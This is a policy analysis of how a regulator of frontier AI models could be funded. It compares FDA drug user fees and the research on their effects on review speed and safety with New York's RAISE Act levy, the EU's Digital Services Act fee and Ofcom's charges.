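The FDA still depends on the yearly budget vote for its PDUFA fees. Under the U.S. Code, it can collect and spend them only "to the extent and in the amount provided in advance" by appropriations acts. When funding lapsed on 1 October 2025, no act covered fees for the new fiscal year. The FDA had no legal authority to collect them, so it stopped accepting submissions that required a fee, Eglovitch (2025) reported in *Shutdown*. The same problem affected animal drugs and medical devices, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2025).

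The FDA could still accept submissions that required no fee, if it had leftover fee money to pay for the reviews. The Pharma Letter's *BRIEF—Non-fee FDA submissions update* (2025) lists requests to begin human trials, changes to approved drugs, rare-disease applications and applications from small companies with waivers. A small company with a waiver could therefore apply, while a large company had to wait even if it was ready to pay the $4.7 million fee.

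Fees it had already collected also helped the FDA keep working during the shutdown. It planned to retain 86 percent of its staff, compared with 59 percent across its parent department as a whole. The drug programme entered the shutdown with about $335 million in available fees, enough for about twelve and a half weeks at its planned rate of spending. The shutdown lasted just over six weeks.

An AI regulator with a similar reserve could finish reviews already under way, but developers could not submit new models that required a fee. If the law forbade release without a review, those models would have to wait for Congress. If it allowed release after a missed deadline, as OpenAI proposes, it would need to specify whether the review period starts when the regulator cannot legally accept the submission. Congress could avoid these problems by giving the regulator standing permission to collect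 and spend fees, as the Obernolte–Trahan draft would for CAISI.

### What would trigger a fee for an AI model?

A drug application covers a particular product and its proposed uses, but an AI developer may train one large model, release it in several sizes and then change each of them repeatedly. If the law counted a base model and three variants as four models instead of one, a $10 million fee per model would cost the developer an extra $30 million, giving it good reason to dispute the definition of a model. With a $2 million fee, the extra cost would be $6 million. Moving most of the cost into an annual charge therefore makes the definition less important, though the law would still need one.

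Regulators can't use a computing threshold to decide when an update has become a new model. Under New York's definition, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations remains a frontier model after any later change, however small. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes automatic approval for licence applications that are substantially similar to existing ones and involve no significant increase in capability. But finding out whether a model is significantly more capable is a large part of the review, so the regulator would have to do some of the testing before it knew whether to charge for the rest.

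Another option is to make updates free. PDUFA charges no application fee for a "supplement", a request to change an approved drug's use, label or manufacture. In fiscal 2024 the FDA's main drug centre recorded 115 original applications and 3,767 supplements of the three main kinds. The annual fees help pay for reviewing supplements. But a company can get a rare-disease drug reviewed without an application fee and later add a common disease through a free supplement. The draft renewal would charge half the full fee for the first such supplement. An AI developer might likewise submit a modest model and add its most powerful abilities through free updates.

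The FDA's medical device programme charges for changes on a sliding scale. In 2027 a full application costs $636,732, one class of significant design change costs $95,510, and notice of certain manufacturing changes costs $10,188. A sliding scale would suit AI better than a single price, provided that safety fixes are free. A developer that discovers its model can be tricked into giving weapons advice should not owe $10 million for fixing the flaw.

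A fee charged only on release would not cover models that companies use only internally, for example to write code or do research. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a plan for government approval of frontier AI, lists unauthorised internal use among the main obstacles to such a scheme. Under Salvador's plan, developers would ask the regulator for permission before they began training. A fee charged at that point would cover internal models, but developers would also pay for training runs that failed. The regulator would still have to find unreported runs. ControlAI would require licences for large data centres partly to prevent such runs.

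Fees could also discourage submissions. Testing by CAISI is voluntary, so a developer could avoid a charge by not asking for a test. The deterrent would be weaker for a compulsory review. Salvador cites a projection that a single training run would cost $1 billion by 2027, and a $10 million fee would be 1 percent of that. A large developer would probably worry much more about a late launch or a bad finding. The fee would matter more to smaller developers, and to any developer deciding whether to submit an inexpensive update now or save it for a later release.

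### Proposals based on drug regulation

Several proposals from 2023 and 2024 used drug regulation as a guide for regulating AI. "Safe before sale" (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew lessons from the FDA for overseeing large general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act, adopted the following year, does not require official approval before such models go on sale.

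Salvador cites the FDA as a success, but most of the steps in the plan come from aircraft certification. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would propose experiments to show the model met them. If the results satisfied the regulator, it would set conditions for using the model. Congress has not enacted such a scheme. Salvador counts the small number of models as a point in favour of approval, since the regulator would have less to review. That would be a weakness for a regulator that depended on review fees, though, because each fee would have to cover a larger share of the fixed costs.

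Early versions of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on frontier AI safety, would have created a state Frontier Model Division, to which developers would have certified their compliance. The division could have charged fees to cover its costs, but the legislature would still have had to appropriate the proceeds. Legislators removed the division from the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month.

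ControlAI makes the most direct comparison with drug fees. Its undated brief, which uses CAISI's original name, calls for an independent agency that would license AI training, large data centres and applications built on licensed models. The brief says the agency "could be funded through fees from those regulated by it", as at the FDA, to align incentives and ensure prompt action. It does not suggest an amount, a way to divide the fees or a minimum level of public funding. It links to the FDA's generic drug programme, where manufacturers pay annual fees based on their size, plus fees for applications and factories. In 2027 the annual fees range from $192,729 to $1,927,291.

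Drug companies can reasonably be asked to pay for prompt decisions, but speed is a less obvious priority for the agency ControlAI wants, which would ban superintelligent systems and could order dangerous models shut down. If licence fees funded that agency, every ban would reduce its future income. An annual charge based on its approved budget would avoid this, because refusing a licence would not reduce the total it collected.

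## What drug user fees did to review speed, safety and priorities

Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) in 1992 amid widespread concern that the FDA took too long to approve drugs. Companies agreed to pay for more reviewers, and in exchange the FDA accepted time limits on its reviews. Approvals became much faster, but researchers still disagree about whether the faster reviews made approved drugs less safe. An AI law could copy the fees without the time limits, so it matters which effects came from the fees and which from the time limits.

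### Faster reviews and more reviewers

The median FDA review took 26.6 months before PDUFA and 9.9 months after a 2012 law widened access to expedited review, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1,355 products approved from 1980 to 2022. Much of the drop came early. Review time for "priority" drugs, which the FDA expects to improve on existing treatments, fell from 20 months to 6 between 1993 and 2001, according to The BMJ.

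The fees may not have caused all of this. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 and found that reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 staff the FDA added. The amount of money for staff seemed to matter much more than its source. The benefit of extra staff appeared several years before PDUFA, and the researchers found no further effect of the law once they accounted for staffing, as Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003) reported.

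Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2005) gave PDUFA more credit in *Industry funding of the FDA*, finding that approval times fell substantially further than they would have without it. The two results are compatible because the fees paid for much of the extra staff after 1992. By fiscal 2016, the fees supported 3,351 full-time posts and supplied 65 percent of the human drugs budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*. Taxes could have funded the same speed, but Congress had been unwilling to provide the money.

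### Gains and losses in life-years

Earlier approval helps patients when a drug works and harms them when it turns out to be dangerous. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) tried to measure both effects in the same units. They estimated how much sooner drugs reached the market under the first two rounds of PDUFA, which ran until 2002, and valued the earlier arrival at $7 billion to $11 billion for companies and $7 billion to $20 billion for patients. At $100,000 per year of life, the combined $14 billion to $31 billion equals 140,000 to 310,000 life-years.

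They compared this with the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, which they estimated at no more than about 56,000 life-years. An earlier version of the paper, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), called this figure "an extreme upper bound". They calculated it by attributing every withdrawal to PDUFA and assuming that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

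The bound was less extreme than it looked, because the researchers counted harm from reports that doctors, patients and companies had sent to the FDA, and most harm goes unreported. The arthritis drug Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004 after evidence that it caused heart attacks, accounted for 1,349 deaths in their data. David Graham and colleagues (2005) compared patients in a Californian health plan who took Vioxx with patients who took similar painkillers. They estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks nationwide, of which 44 percent were fatal. An FDA official dismissed the deaths as the product of a mathematical model. But if Graham's estimate is roughly right, Vioxx alone cost at least $32 billion on Philipson's assumptions, slightly more than the highest estimate of what PDUFA gained.

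PDUFA may not have caused all of that harm, because a slower FDA might still have approved Vioxx. Vioxx was on sale for a little over five years, so if the FDA had approved it a year later and Merck had still withdrawn it in 2004, patients would have avoided roughly a fifth of the harm. PDUFA's net effect could then be positive or negative. That estimate depends far more on one rare mistake than on hundreds of ordinary approvals. The harms people fear most from AI are also rare and very large, so evidence that quick reviews do well on average would not settle much for AI either.

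### Decisions made just before a deadline

Under PDUFA the FDA promises to decide on 90 percent of standard applications within 10 months and 90 percent of priority ones within 6. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared drugs approved in the last two months before these deadlines with drugs approved at other times. They looked for safety withdrawals and new black-box warnings, the most serious kind the FDA puts on a drug's label.

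The FDA first replied that the deadlines were only guidelines, which managers could miss when they needed more time, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Three of its officials then disputed the data. Carpenter admitted omitting "four or five of the black box warnings" but said that the FDA had missed many too, and released the raw data with a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* gave the figures before and after the correction:

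| Version | Severe safety problems, near deadline | Severe safety problems, other drugs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 3% | 5.3 |
| Corrected | 15% | 5% | 3.4 |

The odds ratio is the odds of a problem for drugs approved near a deadline divided by the odds for other drugs, so 1 would mean no difference. It was calculated here from rounded percentages. The corrected data covered 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 226 others, which implies only about 13 problem drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so reclassifying a few drugs changes the result noticeably.

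The link held up in a longer run of data. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved at those times later had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this may be because officials settle the wording of warnings and the plan for managing a drug's risks late in a review, when a deadline may leave too little time for both. The incentives also favour haste, because a missed deadline is obvious at once while a poor decision may take years to show.

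Downing and colleagues (2017) found a smaller effect among 222 newer drugs, which they followed for a median of 11.7 years. Drugs approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05), according to the abstract in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. The study used a broader definition of a safety event, which included FDA safety announcements. It also found fewer safety events among drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days, which suggests another explanation for the pattern. Simple cases may finish early while difficult ones run up to the deadline, so the higher rate near deadlines may come more from differences between the drugs than from less careful review.

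In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017), FDA researchers Schick, Miller and colleagues analysed 219 drugs submitted from late 1997. They found no deadline effect, meaning no link between the timing of approval within the review and later withdrawals or black-box warnings. Two of the researchers had also signed the FDA's 2008 criticism of Carpenter's data. The sample contained only 11 withdrawals and 30 drugs with new warnings, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers concluded that reviewers probably could not have foreseen these problems from the data they had.

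Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) studied haste separately from PDUFA's deadlines in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*. They found that approvals in the US, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea surged every December. That month accounted for 15 percent of US approvals and 21 percent of the others, compared with about 8 percent if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving only in the US and before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries. Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reported adverse effects.

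December is not a legal deadline in any of these places, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September. The researchers concluded that officials were rushing to finish pending work before the year ended. They also checked whether companies had timed their applications to exploit a year-end rush. US drugs whose formal targets called for a decision in December showed no excess of adverse effects, which makes it less likely that companies' timing or riskier drugs explain the harm. The study relies on voluntary reports of harm and cannot measure how many patients gained from getting a drug sooner. But it makes the deadline findings more believable, because the same pattern seems to appear when reviewers rush for reasons unrelated to the drug.

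### Shorter reviews and later warnings

A review can be short without being rushed, so researchers have also tested whether total review time predicts harm. In *The risk we bear*, Olson (2008) studied 310 drugs approved from 1990 to 2001 and counted the serious reactions reported in each drug's first two years. AHRQ, the federal health research agency that helped fund the work, summarized the results in *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*. A review 10 months shorter was associated with 12 percent more serious reactions and 11 percent more reported deaths. After accounting for review speed, Olson found little connection between the fees themselves and reactions.

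Grabowski and Wang (2008), in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, used similar data for drugs introduced from 1992 to 2002 and reached a different conclusion from Olson's. They found that more novel drugs had a higher number of serious adverse events, but that the length of the review made no significant difference. Olson had also allowed for novelty, as well as for how widely doctors prescribed each drug and whether it had gone on sale abroad first. Both studies covered much the same drugs and relied on reports that capture a small and uneven share of the harm.

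Berndt and colleagues found no significant change in the share of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons after PDUFA. Frank and colleagues (2014), in *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings*, counted new black-box warnings as well as withdrawals and followed drugs for up to 16 years. Of every 100 drugs approved after the Act, 26.7 received a new black-box warning or left the market, compared with 21.2 of every 100 approved before it. The researchers said they could not establish that the Act caused the increase. The mix of new drugs changed over those decades. If the FDA had also looked harder for problems or become readier to issue warnings, the rate would have risen similarly without any drop in the quality of its reviews.

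### What fee money could buy

Until 2002 the FDA could use PDUFA fees to hire reviewers but not to monitor the safety of drugs already on sale, according to The BMJ. The 2002 renewal let it spend fees on monitoring newly approved drugs for a limited period, and the 2007 renewal removed the time limit. Vioxx was on the market from 1999 to 2004, so for more than half that time the FDA had to pay for any work on its dangers from appropriations.

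The restriction affected how the agency grew. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed drug safety in 2006. Fees then supplied 42.5 percent of the $518 million budget of the FDA's main drug centre. The Academies found that the centre had used its added staff largely to shorten reviews and improve dealings with industry, rather than to build the full range of skills it needed. They worried that limited resources could delay the detection of risks from new drugs.

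An AI fee could repeat this mistake if the law allowed the regulator to spend it only on reviews before release. Incident reports, standards and retesting of models already in use would then compete for whatever Congress appropriated, while the review team grew with every submission. The law could easily prevent this by including those tasks among the fee's permitted uses from the start. Congress took a decade to add similar tasks to the permitted uses of drug fees.

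### What the goals reward and who negotiates them

Drug companies paid for 75 percent of the FDA's scientific review budgets for branded and generic drugs in 2017, up from 27 percent in 1993, according to ProPublica's *FDA repays industry by rushing risky drugs to market*. The user fees come up for renewal every five years, which gives companies a chance to ask for something in return.

Much of what drug companies ask for is speed and contact with reviewers. In the goals for 2023 to 2027, the FDA promised to hire more than 200 people for its review centres and to add new types of meeting so that companies could talk to its staff earlier and more often, according to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*. It also promised to improve the analysis in Sentinel, its system for finding safety problems after approval. The goals therefore do not reward speed alone, and industry praised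 the Sentinel commitment as well as the others.

The FDA negotiates with industry in private, but the law also requires it to meet separately with patient and consumer groups. In *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*, Ziaks, Koda and colleagues (2026) read the minutes of 22 such meetings across three renewals. Participants discussed "regulatory flexibility" at 18 of them, safety monitoring after approval at 14 and review speed at 11. The meetings were mainly listening sessions built around presentations by FDA staff. Only one organisation that pays for patients' drugs took part, and only in the first of the three renewals.

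Ziaks and colleagues found that 45 of the 54 attendees at the public meetings in the latest round they studied had ties to drug companies. They counted financial, leadership and collaborative relationships, so an attendee with a tie was not necessarily speaking for a company. Still, the public meetings limit industry influence less than they appear to. *Drug Money*, an investigation by the government watchdog POGO, found that drug companies often fund the patient groups that speak at FDA meetings. It opens with a 2016 FDA forum where the head of a patient coalition praised the newly negotiated deal.

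Some researchers think that repeated bargaining has weakened the FDA's standards. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* cites work by Mitchell and colleagues that links the renewals to wider use of accelerated approval and acceptance of less robust clinical data. This is hard to prove, because patient groups also pushed for speed and Congress itself created several of the faster routes. Records of who attends the negotiations and what the FDA promises are good evidence of what companies can ask for, but much weaker evidence that a negotiated goal brought a particular drug to patients.

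### Payment, deadlines and goals as separate causes

Sidney Wolfe, one of Frank's co-authors, argued in Worst Pills, Best Pills (2014) that PDUFA's effects went beyond the money to the legal and cultural changes that came with it. His account fits the evidence better than blaming industry funding for all of this, as critics often do. For example, Jerry Avorn, who worked with Carpenter on the 2008 study, told ProPublica that a paying relationship "creates a dynamic that's not a healthy one".

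There is little evidence that payment by itself made reviews worse. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith found that the source of money mattered little for review speed, and Olson found that fees added little to the risk once speed was held constant. An application fee also gives the FDA no direct reward for approving a drug, since the company pays whatever the decision. But researchers have no comparison agency with the same staff and deadlines and no industry money. If the FDA had a general wish to please the companies that fund it, this would affect every review, so researchers could not detect it by comparing drugs with one another. David Kessler, who helped set up the fees as FDA commissioner, told POGO that they had made the agency stronger on balance but that "subtle biases and effects could creep into the system".

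Tax funding would not remove the pressure to approve drugs. Cohen and colleagues note that the FDA often highlights the number of drugs it has approved when it asks Congress for its annual appropriation. It can easily count those approvals, but nobody sees the injuries avoided when it rejects a drug.

Review deadlines have the strongest evidence against them, though FDA researchers dispute it and difficult cases may explain part of the pattern. Deadlines also do some good, because a common timetable makes it harder for a well-connected firm to get ahead of the others. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* reports that Olson's earlier work found that, after user fees were introduced, a company's characteristics made less difference to how long it waited.

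The performance goals that the agency negotiates with drug companies affect its priorities more than its decisions on individual drugs. The goals also link the fees to review deadlines, because an agency that misses its targets has to explain itself to the companies whose support it needs at the next renewal. Congress could remove that link and still charge the fees by setting the timetable itself or letting the agency set it after public comment.

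### Copying the fee without the deadlines

If Congress charged AI developers a fee and set no deadlines, the regulator would gain staff, as the FDA did, without the rush before formal deadlines, provided it could find people to hire. It would still face informal deadlines, and a developer's announced launch date could easily become one.

Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies for year-end rushes. The first is to cap each month's approvals at twice the average of the previous 11 months. The illustrative regulator, with 20 reviews a year, could then approve only three models a month, and a fourth developer could wait weeks for reasons unrelated to its model. The second is to recheck decisions made in a busy period before they take effect. This would suit a small AI regulator better because it would delay only the models caught in the rush.

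Negotiated goals could return even if Congress left them out at first. Under the Obernolte–Trahan draft, CAISI's power to charge fees would expire after three years. Developers could then offer to support a renewal in return for guaranteed review times, much as drug companies did in 1992. Permanent fee authority would remove that opportunity. Without any timetable, though, five developers would have good reason to lobby for an earlier place in the queue. A published order of review, with targets that evaluators can extend if they give a reason, would be nearly as fair as a deadline and put less pressure on evaluators.

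OpenAI's blueprint, by contrast, would combine a deadline with appropriated money, so the drug evidence on deadlines applies to it even though it contains no review fee. Its deadline would also be harsher, because a model would be released automatically if its review ran late, whereas a drug stays off the market when the FDA runs late. CAISI's evaluators would therefore have to either rush a finding or give none.

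Drug regulation is a poor guide to AI in one important respect. Before a company applies to the FDA, it has usually spent five to ten years on human trials, using methods that regulators and scientists settled long ago, so reviewers mainly judge the results. AI evaluators may have to work out how to measure a dangerous ability before they can look for it, and NIST is still consulting on how to measure uplift. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith found that reviews got shorter with more FDA staff, but extra staff at an AI regulator might spend their first years developing tests, without making reviews any faster. A deadline copied from drug law would put pressure on that development work first, because a regulator could meet the deadline by running the tests it already has.

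## Annual levies on large developers

A levy can fund the development of tests for new AI abilities before any developer has submitted a model. New York will charge one from 2027 under the RAISE Act. The European Union, Britain and the FDA's tobacco programme also charge levies, and much of the trouble they have had comes from deciding how much each company should pay.

### Dividing the budget

A levy of this kind starts with the regulator's budget. The law then picks a *base*, a quantity that the regulator can measure for every covered firm, such as revenue. Each firm pays

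levy = budget × (firm's base ÷ total base of all covered firms).

If the illustrative regulator bases its levy on revenue, developer A pays 200 × 80/200, or $80 million. B pays $60 million, C $40 million, D $15 million and E $5 million. Each of the five developers pays 0.1 percent of its revenue.

If the number of reviews doubles to 40, the regulator's costs rise to $240 million and the rate to 0.12 percent. Income keeps pace with the workload as long as someone has the power to raise the budget. If instead every developer's revenue doubles and the workload doesn't change, the bills stay the same and the rate halves.

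### When the largest payer leaves

If A goes out of business, the other four developers, whose revenue totals $120 billion, have to cover the whole budget. The regulator saves only $8 million a year, because it no longer reviews A's four annual models at $2 million each.

| Developer | Bill with A | Bill without A, same budget | Bill without A or its four reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $80 million | – | – |
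| B | $60 million | $100 million | $96 million |
| C | $40 million | $66.7 million | $64 million |
| D | $15 million | $25 million | $24 million |
| E | $5 million | $8.3 million | $8 million |
| Rate | 0.1% | 0.167% | 0.16% |

When a firm with share *s* of the base leaves and the budget stays the same, every other firm's bill rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). Losing A, which has 40 percent of the base, would raise the others' bills by two-thirds, while losing E would raise them by less than 3 percent.

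The increase might not last. If A's customers moved to the other four developers, the total base would climb back toward $200 billion and the rate would fall toward 0.1 percent. But a levy is usually based on the previous year's accounts, so the bills would reflect the change a year later.

If B bought A, it would owe $140 million and the other three would pay what they paid before, but one company would now supply 70 percent of the regulator's income. A bankruptcy halfway through the year would be harder on the regulator because it would already have sent out the bills. Unless it had a reserve, it would have to wait for the next round of bills to recover whatever A failed to pay.

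A legislature could instead fix the rate at 0.1 percent and fund the regulator with whatever the levy raised. If A left, the other firms' bills would stay the same, but the regulator's income would fall to $120 million, against costs of $192 million. Dividing a fixed budget among the firms is much safer for a regulator with mostly fixed costs, because the remaining firms cover the loss of a payer, though firms will like it less.

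### What to measure

The choice of base decides who pays most, and each candidate has its own weak point.

| Base | Ease of measurement | Ways to avoid it | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Accounts report it, but AI revenue inside a larger group is hard to separate | Bundle AI with other products or book sales elsewhere | A developer with nothing on sale pays nothing |
| Profit | Accounts report it, after many accounting choices | Move profit between affiliates | Loss-making firms pay nothing |
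| Training compute | Mostly known from developers' own records | Train on another model's outputs, or leave some runs unreported | Rewards smaller training runs whatever their risk |
| Research spending | Accounts give a total, but seldom for AI alone | Relabel research as an operating cost | Charges for safety research unless the law excludes it |
| Users | Developers' own counts or outside estimates | Sell through other companies' apps | A free chatbot pays more than a powerful tool with few customers |

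Training compute is an appealing basis for a levy because the laws already use it to define a frontier model, but it works better for deciding who is covered than for dividing the levy among developers. A threshold only requires the regulator to know whether a model used more than 10²⁶ operations, while a levy based on compute would require an exact figure from every developer, which developers treat as a trade secret. Each developer's figure would also vary widely from year to year as large training runs started and finished.

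Revenue is probably the best measure to start with, because auditors check it and a firm can't easily reduce it without losing money. But the law has to say whose revenue counts. Suppose E is the AI arm of a conglomerate with another $295 billion of revenue from advertising and phones. If the law counts the whole group's revenue, E's base rises from $5 billion to $300 billion and the total for all firms to $495 billion. E's bill goes from $5 million to $121 million, and A's falls from $80 million to $32 million. Counting only AI revenue avoids this, but then someone has to decide, for example, how much of a search engine's advertising revenue comes from its AI answers.

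### New York's assessment

New York's levy is set out in a single sentence of the RAISE Act, as the legislature amended it in March 2026. Under the New York State Senate's text, the Department of Financial Services must assess large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for "the operating expenses, including all direct and indirect costs, of administering the obligations" that the Act creates. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

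Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, pay New York's levy. An earlier version of the law identified large developers by their use of computing power, but the amendment adopted California's revenue threshold instead, according to Morrison Foerster's client alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's law imposes similar safety duties but requires no registration or levy. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, a condition that almost any popular chatbot meets. It exempts accredited universities in the state doing academic research.

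The Act does not specify how to calculate the pro rata shares. If the department divided its costs equally among the developers, each of the five illustrative firms would pay $40 million, which is 0.05 percent of A's revenue and 0.8 percent of E's. The revenue threshold suggests that revenue would be a natural base, but nothing in the clause requires it. The Act also sets no ceiling on the levy. The department calculates its own costs and bills the developers, although the legislature still has to appropriate the department's spending.

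The clause clearly covers the costs of registering developers, reviewing incident reports, writing rules and producing the annual safety report that the Act requires from 2028. Indirect costs would presumably include a share of the department's rent, computers and lawyers. A testing laboratory would be much harder to justify, because the Act doesn't require the office to test models. It is also uncertain whether the clause covers enforcement. In November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced a new unit to pursue violations of the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), but the unit belongs to a different agency, whose costs the clause doesn't mention.

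The Act also doesn't say whether developers will have to repay the start-up costs. Financial Services staff began working on the law before it could bring in any money, as WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported in September. Britain's Online Safety Act, by contrast, expressly lets the regulator Ofcom recover its start-up costs through additional fees.

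### Rules still to be written

The department opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January. EconoTimes reports that they must also pay assessments but gives no amount or formula, so they may have to register before they know what they will owe. The office can set the formula by regulation. Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026) says the office must first publish a proposal and take comments, and advises developers to watch for the proposal.

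The department's charges on cryptocurrency firms are the closest guide to what it might do. CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* describes an annual assessment based on the average dollar value of the currency a firm holds for customers and its number of New York transactions in the previous calendar year. Each measure sorts firms into small, medium and large. Blockworks' *NY Wants Crypto Startups To Pay 5 Times Per Year for BitLicense* reported that the department proposed to send each firm four quarterly bills and then a final one. A final bill is useful when costs are hard to predict, because it can correct the earlier estimates.

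Basing the levy on two measures would make it harder for an AI developer to escape it by changing one number. Revenue and research spending would be a sensible pair. The crypto rule's size bands would be a poor fit. When one of dozens of crypto firms moves from medium to large, the others' bills barely change, but the same move among five AI developers could change every bill noticeably. The legislature granted the power to charge crypto firms in April 2022, and the department adopted the final rule a year later. At that pace, a rule for AI developers would arrive in spring 2027.

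Penalties for not paying look weak. The office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it. Davis Polk reads the daily fine as also covering late payment, but the statute applies it only to the disclosure statement, which is also how *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes it. A developer that doesn't pay owes "an amount equal to the assessments owed", which could mean the overdue bill itself or an additional penalty of the same size. Even if the daily fine applied to late payment, a full year of it would come to $365,000, less than a tenth of what E owes the illustrative regulator.

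The stronger sanction bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it pays its share. A company would probably not give up the state's customers to save 0.1 percent of its revenue, but it might well go to court over a formula it thought unfair.

### Well-funded developers with no revenue

A company can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model before it has anything to sell. It would fall below New York's revenue threshold and pay no levy, even though the office would still spend time on its incident reports. A bill introduced in October 2026 would change the threshold to cover frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, partly to include companies without public products (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*).

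Counting three years together is a good idea because it smooths out the cost of a single large training run. But being covered by the law doesn't determine how much a company owes. If the department divided the bill by revenue, a covered developer with no sales would owe nothing. If that developer submitted two models to the illustrative regulator, costs would rise by $4 million and the five existing payers would cover all of it. To charge such a developer, the department would need to include spending in the base or set a minimum payment.

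The same bill would also give the office much more to do. It would receive quarterly reports on how far companies had automated their AI research, and it could limit the computing power they use for training when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. A levy tied to the office's costs would grow with its work, so the legislature could add such duties without finding new tax money. But legislators would also have less reason to ask what each new duty costs.

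Federal opposition is the main threat to the levy's stability. A presidential order directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and an analysis by the law firm DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), names New York's and California's laws as possible prime targets. Spangler reported that the administration has also set up a task force to bring such cases. If a court struck down only the assessment, the Act's severability clause would preserve the other duties, and New York would have to pay for administering them some other way. If Congress overrode those duties, the levy would have almost nothing left to fund.

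### The EU's fee on large platforms

Since 2023, the European Commission has charged a levy under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Services pay it if the Commission has designated them as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission estimates the cost of supervision and divides it among these services according to their average monthly users. The total in the first year was about €45 million.

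The Act then caps each provider's fee at 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income in the previous financial year. Net income is profit after all costs and taxes, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. Amazon lost $2.7 billion in 2022 and so owed nothing for the first fee, despite having many European customers. The Commission's rules spread the uncollected amount over providers that are still below their own caps.

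Meta received a bill of about €11 million. That is almost exactly 0.05 percent of its 2022 profit of $23.2 billion, so the cap appears to have limited its bill. Meta and TikTok both sued. Meta complained that some companies with many users paid nothing while others paid a disproportionate amount. TikTok argued that the Commission had counted people twice if they used both a phone and a laptop, and that it should not have used the whole corporate group's profits to set the cap.

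In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for both companies on a point of procedure. The Commission had set out its method of counting users in those decisions, but the court held that the method was an essential part of the fee and should have been adopted in a *delegated act*, a general rule that the European Parliament and member governments can veto. To avoid disruption, the court kept the fees in force while the Commission corrected the fault, for no more than 12 months after the judgments became final. The Commission said that only a formal correction was needed and that it would adopt the method in a delegated act.

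The ruling did not change the profit cap. An AI regulator should set its counting method in a general rule before sending the first bill. New York needs such a rule because it has left "pro rata" undefined. User counts would probably cause even more argument in AI than they did for social networks, because one business customer may run a model on behalf of millions of people who never open an account with the developer.

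### A profit cap for AI developers

AI developers can have very large revenues and no profits, because they spend so much on computing and research. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025 but made a heavy loss. It reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature that year, well over the Digital Services Act's threshold for designation. Under the Act's cap on fees, a designated service whose owner had lost money the year before would owe nothing, however many users it had.

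Suppose the illustrative regulator adopted the same cap. Developer A earns $20 billion in profit, B earns $10 billion, and C, D and E all lose money. The cap limits A's levy to $10 million and B's to $5 million. The regulator collects $15 million of the $200 million it needs and can't shift the rest because both profitable firms have reached their limits.

Raising the cap to 1 percent of profit would eliminate the shortfall, but A and B would then fund the whole regulator while C, D and E, which it also supervises, would pay nothing. A could pay up to $200 million and B up to $100 million, enough to cover their own shares and the $60 million that C, D and E would otherwise owe. If A and B split that $60 million in proportion to revenue, A would pay $114.3 million in total and B $85.7 million.

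At the original cap of 0.05 percent of profit, the five developers would need $400 billion in combined profit, twice their covered revenue, to fund the regulator. The EU's cap works better for platforms because the bill is small and several of the payers are among the most profitable companies in the world. An AI law could instead protect firms from an excessive bill by capping the levy at a share of revenue. With a limit of 0.2 percent, the illustrative regulator could still collect its whole budget without A, since the rate would rise only to 0.16 percent.

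### Lessons from Ofcom and tobacco

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, charges online services an annual fee to fund its enforcement of the Online Safety Act, starting in 2026–27. The fee is a percentage of a firm's worldwide revenue connected with the regulated service. Firms pay only if that revenue reaches £250 million, and those with less than £10 million of revenue connected with UK users are exempt. Ofcom estimated that the rate would be 0.02 to 0.03 percent.

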